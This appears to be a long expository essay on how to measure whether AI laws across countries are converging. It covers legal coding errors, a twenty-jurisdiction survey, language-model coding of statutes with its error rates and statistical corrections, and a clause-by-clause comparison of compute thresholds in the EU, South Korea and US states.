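An index of company law shows how much coding errors can matter. In *Law and Finance* (1998), the economist Rafael La Porta and three colleagues scored 49 countries on six rights that protect shareholders against directors, such as voting by mail and a first claim on newly issued shares. Each right earned a country one point, so the "antidirector rights index" ran from 0 to 6. Countries with English-style common law averaged 4.0, compared with 2.3 for countries with French-style civil law. Over a hundred articles later used the index.

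The legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the laws with local lawyers. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), he corrected the scores of 33 of 46 countries. The correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.53, so the original scores explain about 28% of the variation in the corrected ones. The corrected index no longer showed that common-law countries protected shareholders better, and it no longer predicted the size of countries' stock markets.

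These errors arose in a mature field of law, with only six items per country. A survey of AI laws may have dozens of items and far fewer court decisions or textbooks to help coders interpret the laws.

The index also used a cutoff to turn numbers into points, which hid some large changes and exaggerated some small ones. A country earned one of the six points if shareholders needed no more than 10% of the capital to call a special meeting. Lowering the requirement from 20% to 11% would have earned nothing, while lowering it from 11% to 10% would have earned a full point. An AI index that gave a point for "reports within 15 days" would have the same problem.

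Adding up points hides which rights countries share. If two countries each have three of the six rights but none in common, both score 3 and their totals show perfect sigma-convergence. Researchers measuring convergence should therefore compare countries item by item rather than by total score.

La Porta and colleagues also scored each country only once. In a project based at the University of Cambridge, John Armour, Simon Deakin, Mathias Siems and others built indices that follow the law year by year. They gave part of a point for weaker versions of a right and counted listing rules and codes of conduct as well as statutes. The most detailed index has 60 variables for five countries from 1970 to 2005. Priya Lele and Siems compared these countries variable by variable and found that their laws converged from 1993, and faster after 2001. A second index, with ten variables for 20 countries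 from 1995 to 2005, shows civil-law countries catching up with common-law ones.

Unlike Spamann, Armour and colleagues found stronger protection in common-law countries. The two indices cover different rights and countries, so both findings may be correct. Armour and colleagues attribute this lead to a head start, because the emerging global standard came mainly from Anglo-American practice. A checklist that reflects one legal tradition will tend to show that tradition ahead and others catching up. A checklist for AI law that draws on the EU AI Act could easily show the EU ahead for the same reason.

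### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues coded documents from twenty "AI middle powers" provision by provision. They define these as jurisdictions that matter for AI but have no frontier developer of their own. The twenty are the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI (or a subclass such as generative AI) or contained provisions responding to risks specific to it. By 30 July 2026 the team had found 101 qualifying documents, including statutes, strategies and unpassed bills.

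The coding covered provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models and verifying claims about them; setting prohibitions and monitoring breaches; and reporting serious incidents. It identified 382 positive provisions, meaning those that contain something in at least one area. The number of jurisdictions that look alike falls quickly as the test of similarity becomes stricter.

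| Test | Jurisdictions that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A provision in at least one area | 19 |
| A provision in all four areas | 11 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 |
| Binding AI-wide law in all four areas | 1 |

The EU is the only jurisdiction in the last row, and its law also applies in France and Germany. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, while the EU has 26 and Brazil 18.

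Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force", meaning that their documents cover similar functions but differ in whether the provisions bind anyone, and whom. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on systemic risk assessment, but only four have put any into hard law. Almost half of the provisions in that area (46%) give the task to a public authority, so a British commitment to monitor the market counts as similar to a Korean duty on companies to assess their own systems.

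Binding law can also leave out the companies that build the models. The UK has 12 binding provisions, more than any jurisdiction except the EU and Brazil. All 12 are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Three quarters of the binding instruments in the survey don't define general-purpose AI. Non-binding documents define it more often, although the definition has less effect there.

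Prohibitions show the same pattern. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that prohibitions are most common where existing law, such as criminal law, already covered the conduct. For example, a government can ban AI-generated sexual images of children by amending an existing law, but it has no such law to amend if it wants to ban models that resist being shut down.

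### Confirmed absences

The survey also contains 205 confirmed absences, where the team looked for a provision and found none. The researchers used the same search terms everywhere, examined official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, and checked the results with an outside expert. If they couldn't complete the search, they recorded the coverage as uncertain. They recorded that South Africa is blank in all four areas because its only candidate, a draft national AI policy, was withdrawn in April 2026.

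This solves one problem with shared absences, because a researcher who counts two jurisdictions as both lacking a duty now knows that someone checked for it. The researcher still can't tell whether either government considered the duty and rejected it.

Most of the 205 recorded absences appear to describe what individual instruments lack, rather than national gaps. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas could produce at most 80 national gaps, and the summary table has only 25 blank cells, even with three subnational units listed separately. A strategy that doesn't mention incident reporting may add an absence to the count even if another law in the same country requires such reporting.

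A confirmed absence of a duty is less certain than a finding that the duty exists, because readers can check a quoted provision against the law but would have to repeat the whole search to check an absence. Schwab and colleagues accept that a better-resourced search, or one by native speakers, might overturn some of their confirmed absences.

### How far to trust the survey

The survey describes the jurisdictions' laws on a single date, so "converge" here means that those laws resemble one another. Schwab and colleagues recommend repeating the survey after twelve months, which would give the first real test of change.

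The study's design also explains part of the resemblance. The researchers chose the four areas in advance and searched for them by name, so it isn't surprising that most jurisdictions address them. Governments might differ far more on subjects outside the survey, such as copyright or access to computing power. The framework draws partly on the EU AI Act, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU covers it most completely. To reduce the effect, they set a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does and accepted definitions of narrower classes such as generative AI. The pattern held when they reran the main results without the 12 instruments that qualified only through a narrower definition.

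The researchers used a purposive sample, choosing jurisdictions for regional spread, influence and languages they could read, so the results don't reliably generalise to other countries. The sample leaves out the US and China, where companies build most frontier models, and includes France and Germany alongside the EU, whose law binds them.

My main concern with most surveys of this kind would be the coders, and this one gives readers little to go on.

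Each jurisdiction was coded by only one of five researchers, so an apparent difference between two countries could come from how their coders interpreted the laws. Schwab and colleagues report no kappa or other measure of agreement between coders. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest. But they reviewed a finished report, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a missing law than a questionable coding decision.

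A few inconsistencies show how much the results can depend on one coding decision. The summary table shows a provision on evaluation for Taiwan, but the text lists Taiwan among the jurisdictions with none. This may be why the number of jurisdictions active in at least three areas is sixteen in the abstract and fifteen in the conclusion. A Brazilian judicial council's resolution on AI in the courts is counted as hard law in the findings but labelled soft law in the reference list. The resolution apparently accounts for ten provisions. Counting them as soft law would lower the binding share from 22% to 20%, and the EU and Brazil would no longer account for more than half of all binding provisions.

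A broader definition of force would have a larger effect in the other direction. Adding the 55 provisions that are recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers would raise the share to about 37%. The general finding would still hold, because most provisions would have no enforceable duty behind them, but the 22% figure depends on how force is defined.

Language models helped produce 471 of the 587 records (80%), including 98 from translated text. They found candidate provisions and proposed codes, and a researcher checked every field against the source. This is much safer than unchecked extraction, though people who see a proposed answer first may be inclined to accept it. A recoding like Spamann's would be the best test. The list of instruments and the definitions are public, but other researchers have to request the provision records.

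### National strategies over time

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* looks at change over time across 74 English-language national strategies from 2017 to 2025. The researchers read the strategies to draw up a list of goals, approaches and principles, then reread them to record which of these each strategy contained. They kept the passage supporting each code so that others can check their decisions.

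Supporting national AI research is a goal in 71 strategies, building national capacity in 61, and becoming an AI leader in 59. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and only 15 include national security. The study concludes that convergence on economic and research goals accelerated after 2020.

The evidence for that acceleration is weak. The study counts how many strategies published in each year contain a given code, but the total number of strategies varies a lot, with 18 in 2019, 5 in 2022 and 12 in 2024. A goal that appeared in two thirds of strategies every year would have counts of about 12, 3 and 8 in those years, which looks like a fall and then a recovery. The study acknowledges this problem and notes that percentages would also mislead because some years have so few strategies. Pooling the years into two periods would help, since 35 strategies date from 2017–20 and 39 from 2021–25.

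Different countries also publish in different years, so a change between two years may reflect which countries published. The sample counts updated strategies as separate documents, so a government that repeats its own goals adds to the apparent agreement. Some of the most common goals, including building capacity and becoming an AI leader, were present throughout, which is evidence that the strategies were similar from the start rather than converging.

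The study also compares national strategies with regional ones and finds the closest match in the African Union. It suggests that governments with limited capacity used the regional strategy as a template. That is plausible, but only for national strategies published after the regional one. The EU strategy in this comparison dates from 2025, so Ireland's 2024 strategy can't have been based on it, although both may have drawn on the EU's 2018 plan.

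Even a clear trend in strategies would be weaker evidence of convergence than one in laws. A strategy sets out what a government hopes to do, and nobody can breach it. A government can easily add "ethical AI" to its list of principles, but a legal duty creates costs for companies and work for regulators, so someone usually opposes it. Topics missing from a strategy are also hard to interpret. According to the study, a government may leave national security out of its AI strategy because it has a separate defence strategy.

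### Broad categories and narrow ones

Broad categories can make jurisdictions appear to agree purely by chance. Suppose a category such as "transparency" contains several narrow duties, and each jurisdiction has a 20% chance of adopting each one, independently of the others. The table shows how often jurisdictions would appear to agree.

| Narrow duties in the category | Jurisdictions with at least one | Pairs in which both have at least one |
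|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% |
| 20 | 99% | 98% |

When the transparency category contains ten narrow duties, both laws regulate transparency in 80% of pairs, but a typical pair shares only about 11% of the duties found in either law. For example, one law may require labels on AI-generated images while the other requires technical documents for a regulator.

Giardini and Fritz (2024) of Digital Policy Alert found that governments use different requirements to carry out the same OECD principle, which helps explain why so few requirements were shared by all the jurisdictions in the 2024 comparison of rulebooks. Of 74 national strategies, 68 endorse ethical AI, but fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity, and fewer than 35 include diversity and inclusion.

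Jurisdictions can also address the same risk with different rules. Schwab and colleagues found loss of control over AI systems in documents from four jurisdictions. Emirati ethics guidance states that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales covers real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits companies not to proceed in certain circumstances. A coder would record four matches under a single category for loss of control, but none when comparing what triggers each rule.

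Categories can also be too narrow. If every deadline, definition and recipient has to match, almost no two laws will agree, and a coder could miss a real shift towards incident reporting because one country allows 15 days and another allows 14. Schwab and colleagues faced a similar choice when they coded prohibitions. They used three types because dividing prohibitions only into behaviours and uses would have put nearly all of them in one group.

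A nested codebook lets researchers use both broad and narrow categories. Coders can record the topic, then the specific duty, then its deadline and trigger, and researchers can report the trend at each level. Broad categories are useful mainly in the early years, when many governments have no rules on a topic. Once almost every jurisdiction has something in a category, as with the 71 of 74 strategies that support research, the measure can hardly rise further, and only the narrower levels can show whether the rules are still becoming more alike.

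## Using language models to code laws

Coding 200 AI provisions from each of twenty jurisdictions on ten questions at two dates would require 80,000 decisions. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could make them in days. Schwab and colleagues used models only to propose codes, and a researcher checked every one. Larger projects use the model's codes directly and have people check a sample, so their results depend on the model's error rate and on whether that rate differs between countries.

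### From codebook to prompt

The first step is to split each law into pieces that the model can read one at a time. A clause often makes no sense alone, because an item in a list may depend on an opening sentence several paragraphs earlier, and a key term may be defined in another chapter. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford University system, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), that adds the missing context. It aims for pieces of about 1,000 words, because pieces under 100 words often lacked context and those over 2,000 were too complex for the model to handle reliably. It then attaches to each piece the headings above it, the definitions of any defined terms, the opening words of any broken-up sentence and any later clause that modifies the meaning.

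The prompt contains the codebook's category, rules for borderline cases and perhaps a few examples. For each piece of the law, the model returns an answer and the exact words that support it. Software can catch invented quotations by checking that those words appear in the law. It can't detect when the model has misread a real passage, and a "no" answer has no passage to check.

People then code a sample without seeing the model's answers. The two most important rates to check are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real duties that the model finds. Specificity is the share of provisions without the duty that the model correctly marks as lacking it. Researchers should measure both on provisions they didn't use while improving the prompt, or the rates will look too good. If the rates are acceptable, they stop changing the prompt and run it on all the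 provisions.

### One large legal code

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on tasks that people had failed to complete. In 1982, US Justice Department lawyers tried to count federal crimes, and after two years they had only an estimate of about 3,000. The US Code now has about 33 million words. STARA used Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B model to classify provisions from the Code and, for a third task, from San Francisco's municipal code and city resolutions.

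| Task | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that agencies owe Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

Precision is the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right. Surani and colleagues estimated it by checking 50 results per task, so the 98% for crimes means 49 out of 50, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 90%. They measured recall against existing lists. The list of crimes came from a search for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA also uses a keyword filter to narrow down its candidates. The search and the filter could miss the same oddly worded crimes, and the test wouldn't detect those misses. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that the misses may be correlated.

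Duplicates can also inflate a count. An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 criminal provisions instead of 1,983 because of a mistake in removing repeated sections. A similar mistake in a study of AI law could make a country with a long, repetitive statute look more heavily regulated than it is.

### Fifty states and the same questions

Coding AI laws across countries is harder than searching a single legal code, because each legislature writes laws with its own vocabulary and structure. The closest tests of language models on this task concern American unemployment insurance. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend about six months on each edition of a 200-page comparison of the states' laws. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into a set of questions and answers called LaborBench. A typical question is whether a given state lets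 people have income tax withheld from their benefits.

Hariri and Ho tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. A search tool gave each model the five sections of state law that seemed most relevant. The best combination of search tool and model answered 72% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and the average was 66%. Three of the models also answered without any legal text and averaged 54%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

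The models often answered wrongly even when they had been given the right law. In 30 answers that Hariri and Ho checked by hand, the search had found the right section in 93% of cases, but the model cited it in only 73%. When it did cite the right section, about one answer in five was still wrong. A quotation therefore makes an answer easier to check, but the answer may still be wrong.

One of the mistakes would matter a lot to a study of convergence, because it made two rules with nearly the same wording look different. Colorado and federal law both define an employer partly as someone who employed a person on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for federal law.

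*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench to test STARA and two commercial products whose vendors promise surveys of all fifty states.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after rechecking the official answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

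Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions it should have found. For example, the Labor Department listed 38 states that have an alternative way to work out whether someone with low recent wages qualifies for benefits. STARA found 37 such states, Lexis+ AI 19 and Westlaw AI 49. A researcher would conclude that almost every state has the rule if they used Westlaw AI, but that only a minority do if they used Lexis+ AI.

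Some of this comes from how the products accept questions. Westlaw AI limits questions to 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the context. Lexis+ AI accepts much longer questions, but its answers were inconsistent. When Afane and colleagues asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of the 24 answers they tested changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

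### Why STARA made mistakes

Afane and colleagues examined each of STARA's errors. STARA produced 181 apparent false positives, answering "yes" where the official comparison had "no". It seems to have misread the law in 44 of these. For example, one Michigan provision lets the state share information with the federal food stamp programme. STARA treated it as allowing the state to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, which it doesn't. Two more errors came from citing another state's law.

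Many of the 44 misreadings involved rules that had expired but were still printed in the legal code. For example, Michigan's code contains a benefit formula that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and the prompt hadn't specified whether to count such rules. A prompt for coding AI laws should specify whether expired rules count.

The misses had different causes. To save computing time, the researchers ran a keyword filter before the model read the laws, and it sometimes removed provisions with unusual wording. Two of the 40 question types accounted for about a third of the misses. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on part-time work was in regulations or policy documents, but STARA had searched only statutes. A study of AI law that searched only statutes would miss much of what China requires.

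None of these tests used a model released in the second half of 2026. Current models are much stronger and probably misread fewer provisions. But a better model can't find a rule in a document that nobody collected, or one that a filter has already removed.

### Mistakes in the human answers

The remaining 135 apparent false positives were real provisions that the Labor Department's attorneys had missed. Judging by the published error rates, the attorneys missed about one in six of the provisions now known to exist. In Michigan alone, they missed nine provisions across 31 questions.

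The corrected accuracy of 92% may be slightly too high. Afane and colleagues rechecked the cases where STARA and the attorneys disagreed, but not those where both had found nothing. They also didn't fully recheck the commercial products' results. On the three questions they examined closely, 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 apparent false positives were real provisions, compared with 5 of Westlaw AI's 47, so both products' scores would rise somewhat after a full review.

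### The MIT and CSET map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET run the largest project to apply this approach to AI policy. It classifies the documents in AGORA, the mostly American archive described earlier. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) reports on the pilot, which classified over 950 documents by the risks, industries and organisations they cover. According to CSET, the team first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The update, which CSET announced in 2026 under the same title, covers over 1,000 documents and adds categories such as legislative status.

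CSET's announcement of the pilot gives no figures for agreement between the models and the reviewers. The test was small, with six documents scored for 24 risks each (144 decisions), and some of the rarer risks may not appear in any of the documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six came from US jurisdictions, so the test doesn't measure how well the model codes foreign or translated laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and that it relies on spot checks to find misclassifications in the meantime.

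The model scores each document on each risk: 1 if the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it describes clear governance measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The category "governance failure" has caused the most trouble. A document should count as covering it only if it describes how oversight might fail, but almost any AI law describes some form of oversight. An undated project page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative ranks governance failure among the most covered risks, then warns that the model's understanding of the term is "not correct enough" for anyone to use that finding.

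A newer page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative repeats the ranking without the specific warning. It does include a general caution that the model tends to overestimate coverage wherever a document uses governance-related language, and that the scores indicate only broad patterns. In September 2026, Hung and colleagues still listed governance among the risks that US federal documents cover most. Their finding may be right, but it relies on one of the least reliable categories in the data.

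The scoring method also seems to have changed between the two releases. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that the update replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. If so, a difference in scores between the releases may reflect the new method rather than a change in the law. The newsletter also reports that the model classed most documents as hard law, but only 44% of these were in force, while 43% were defunct and 12% were proposals. Counting binding duties would therefore require checking each document's status as well as its label.

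Even perfectly accurate scores would measure what Hung and colleagues call "documentary attention", not whether countries' laws impose the same duties. The map is most useful for finding subjects that AI policy neglects, such as risks from several AI systems interacting.

### Questions about two countries at once

A researcher could skip the coding and ask a model how two countries' rules compare. The search system in *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, which covers 68 jurisdictions, can do this by having GPT-4o write an answer from the five top-ranked passages. The paper reports results for 49 questions, scored from 0 to 1 by another model, GPT-4.

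Answers about one jurisdiction scored 0.92 for relevance, but comparisons scored only 0.75. Almost all the answers stayed close to their sources, and comparisons averaged 0.88 for faithfulness. Comparisons were weaker because the search tends to return several similar passages from one country and none from the other. When asked to compare the Egyptian and Indian AI strategies, the system described Egypt's in detail but responded that its sources lacked specific information about India's, although the corpus contained two Indian documents. Countries with few documents were more likely to be left out of a comparison, and the failures included questions about African and South American jurisdictions.

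The automatic scores don't measure legal correctness. One correct answer about the EU's data protection law scored only 0.5 for faithfulness because the search had returned sentence fragments. The paper suggests splitting each comparison into separate questions about each country and combining the answers, which is close to what a codebook does.

### How errors distort a trend

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the true share of laws with a certain duty is $p$. The share that the model reports is

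$$q=0.9p+0.2(1-p)$$

If the true share of laws with the duty rises from 20% to 40%, the reported share rises from 34% to 48%. The reported share is too high at both dates, but it rises by only 14 points instead of 20. The overstatement is larger for rare duties. If only 5% of laws have the duty, the reported share is 23.5%, and about four in five of the model's "yes" answers are wrong.

If researchers know the two error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

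$$\hat p=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the first date, this gives (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7, or 20%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It depends on good estimates of the error rates. If specificity is really 0.85 but the researchers use 0.80, they would estimate 14% when the true figure is 20%.

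The formula also fails if researchers apply the same pair of error rates to groups of laws that the model codes with different accuracy. The table shows an invented example in which 60% of English-language laws and 60% of translated laws contain a duty at both dates, and there are no false positives. At the first date, the model finds 95% of the duties in English-language laws and 70% of those in translated laws. At the second date, a newer model finds 90% of the duties in translated laws.

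| | English laws | Translated laws | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share, both dates | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Reported at the first date | 57% | 42% | 15 points |
| Reported at the second date | 57% | 54% | 3 points |

At the first date, the English-speaking countries appear to be well ahead. By the second, the others appear to have caught up, though no law has changed. Running the same model on both sets of laws would remove the false convergence, but the English-speaking countries would still wrongly appear to be ahead. Companies also withdraw old models, so a long-running study may do better with an open-weight model, such as the one STARA uses, which researchers can store themselves.

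### Correction with a human-coded sample

A random sample coded by people can correct for errors that researchers don't fully understand. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their version prediction-powered inference. The model codes all $N$ provisions and people code a random $n$ of them. If $\hat y$ is the model's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $y$ is the human answer, the corrected share is

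$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

Suppose the model finds a duty in 48% of 1,000 provisions. In a random sample of 100 of them, it finds the duty in 47 and people find it in 39. The model's rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 40%.

A mediocre model saves little human work once researchers correct for its errors. With the error rates used above, 100 human-coded provisions plus the model's answers are about as informative as 156 human-coded provisions alone. If the model were wrong on only 5% of provisions, the same combination would be as informative as nearly 500 human-coded provisions.

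Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It replaces each of the model's answers with

$$\tilde y_i=\hat y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the provision and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing that provision for human coding. If people code one provision in ten, a duty that the model missed and a person found gets the value 10, because it also represents missed duties among the provisions nobody checked. Researchers can then use the corrected values in a regression, for example to test whether laws passed later have more duties in common. They can also sample translated laws more heavily than English ones, as long as they record the probabilities. Egami and colleagues found that uncorrected labels can badly bias results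 even when the model is 80–90% accurate.

Both methods correct the model towards the human answers, so they can't fix the coders' mistakes. If the Labor Department's attorneys had supplied the sample, the correction would have removed many provisions that STARA had rightly found. At least two people should therefore code the sample of AI laws and recheck every provision where the model disagrees with them.

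### The choice of prompt

A small change to a prompt can reverse the measured trend. Suppose 30 of 100 documents require incident reports in 2024 and another 30 recommend them. By 2026, 45 require them and 10 recommend them. If the prompt is whether a document "requires" reports, the count rises from 30 to 45, but if the wording is "calls for", which covers recommendations too, the count falls from 60 to 55. Both prompts sound reasonable, and a researcher who tries several might keep the one with the more interesting result.

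Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and labels from small models for about half. Accurate models did better but still made mistakes, especially when the true effect was small. By choosing among a few models and rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could make almost anything look statistically significant.

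They were also less optimistic about statistical correction than its inventors. The common methods reduced false findings but caused researchers to miss more real ones, partly because a small human-labelled sample often can't establish whether a modest trend is real. Human labels still helped researchers avoid false findings and choose a model. Studies of AI law could reduce the risk by publishing the prompt before running it, then reporting how much the result changes across several reworded prompts and at least two models.

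### Familiarity with the EU AI Act

Language models have probably been trained on far more text about the EU AI Act than about most other AI laws. A model might therefore answer questions about the EU partly from its training data and code its law more accurately than a Peruvian or Kenyan one. This would have the same effect as the difference between English and translated laws, and would tend to exaggerate the EU's lead. The model might also read EU concepts into other laws, for example by treating South Korea's "high-impact" systems as equivalent to the EU's "high-risk" ones and filling in duties that the Korean text doesn't contain. This would exaggerate how far other countries have followed the EU.

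No published study appears to have tested for this bias in AI law, but LaborBench provides some indirect evidence. Without any legal text, the models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi, so they seem to know some states' laws better than others. When the models were given the text, scores varied about as much, from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. The text generally helped more for states with small populations, raising Idaho's score by 0.30 and California's by only 0.05.

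Hariri and Ho don't explain the pattern. The models' training data may have included more about California, but its code is also the largest, with nearly 160,000 sections, which could make the right provision harder to find.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether a model relies on its memory of a law when coding it. They could take provisions from several countries, remove the names of the jurisdictions, replace distinctive terms such as "provider" and "high-risk" with neutral ones, and check whether the codes change. They could also alter a copy of the EU AI Act, for instance by changing a deadline from 15 days to 20 or deleting a duty. A model that still reports the original deadline or the deleted duty is relying on its memory of the act.

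## Compute thresholds and testing duties compared clause by clause

The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all have compute thresholds in their AI laws, but they use them in three different ways and cover different models. A coder who asked only whether each law has a threshold would record five matching answers and miss these differences. Testing duties vary even more. China and the UK also assess AI models, apparently without any compute threshold.

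### What the number measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from data. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens of data would need about $5\times10^{25}$ operations.

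Legislators base thresholds on compute because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because developers can estimate compute before training, whereas capabilities only become clear later, through testing. The nearest thing to an official rationale is a review clause in California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The clause requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

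Compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a model below a fixed threshold may eventually be as capable as one that exceeded it a few years earlier. California's legislature anticipated this, warning in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

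The laws also differ in which computation they count. The three American laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model. The preamble to the EU AI Act also includes the generation of synthetic training data, which the American texts don't mention. If a developer uses $8\times10^{25}$ operations for training and another $4\times10^{25}$ to generate training text, the EU total is $1.2\times10^{26}$, but the developer could argue that the American total is only $8\times10^{25}$. A model could therefore exceed the threshold in one law but not in another law with the same threshold.

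Printed thresholds need checking because formatting errors can change the number. The online text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the threshold as "1026" because the page has lost its superscript. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prints it as "10º26". Both mean $10^{26}$, as in California, but software that read the Illinois text literally would record a threshold of 1,026 operations.

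### What crossing the threshold does

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. As Schwab and colleagues summarise Article 51, regulators can establish such capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, but the act presumes that any model above $10^{25}$ floating-point operations has them. The provider of such a model has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject this argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of business users.

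The Commission's guidelines give a second number, $10^{23}$, as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. A coder who recorded it as the EU's threshold for systemic risk would understate that threshold by a factor of 100.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to its Enforcement Decree. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes Article 23(1) of the draft, which applies safety duties to a system only if its training used at least $10^{26}$ operations and it meets criteria published by the science minister. Those criteria must reflect the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. A system therefore has to meet three conditions, on compute, technology and risk. The ministry reportedly said in January 2026 that no existing model met all three.

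Law firms' summaries of the Korean rule disagree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) mentions only the compute threshold, which makes it sound sufficient by itself. Baker Botts describes the drafts as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, so a system below the threshold could also be covered. Under the draft decree, a system must meet both the compute threshold and other conditions. A study that relied on summaries could record any of these three rules, depending on which summary the coder found first.

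California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than $10^{26}$ operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks. None of the three laws creates a presumption for the developer to rebut or lets an agency designate a smaller model. The revoked federal Executive Order 14110 also used $10^{26}$, so the states and Korea may have the same figure partly because of a shared source. The current federal scheme for frontier models sets no number and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

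The American laws add a revenue test, which the EU presumption and the Korean conditions lack. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

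| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Can the law reach a smaller model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can rebut | Yes, by designation |
| South Korea (draft decree) | $10^{26}$ | Safety duties, if the system also meets the minister's criteria | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | $10^{26}$ | The model is a frontier model | No |

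Schwab and colleagues record a power to designate models in Korea. But if the final decree kept the draft's wording, a model must meet both the compute condition and the minister's criteria, so the criteria couldn't extend the rules to a model below $10^{26}$.

The evidence suggests that China has no compute threshold. Its 2023 measures on generative AI don't contain one, and the overview of Chinese rules in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) doesn't mention one. The overview is weak evidence, though, because it is part of a news article and China's legal system relies on many separate measures and standards. For the UK, a systematic search by Schwab and colleagues found definitions based on descriptions of models and their outputs, but no numerical trigger.

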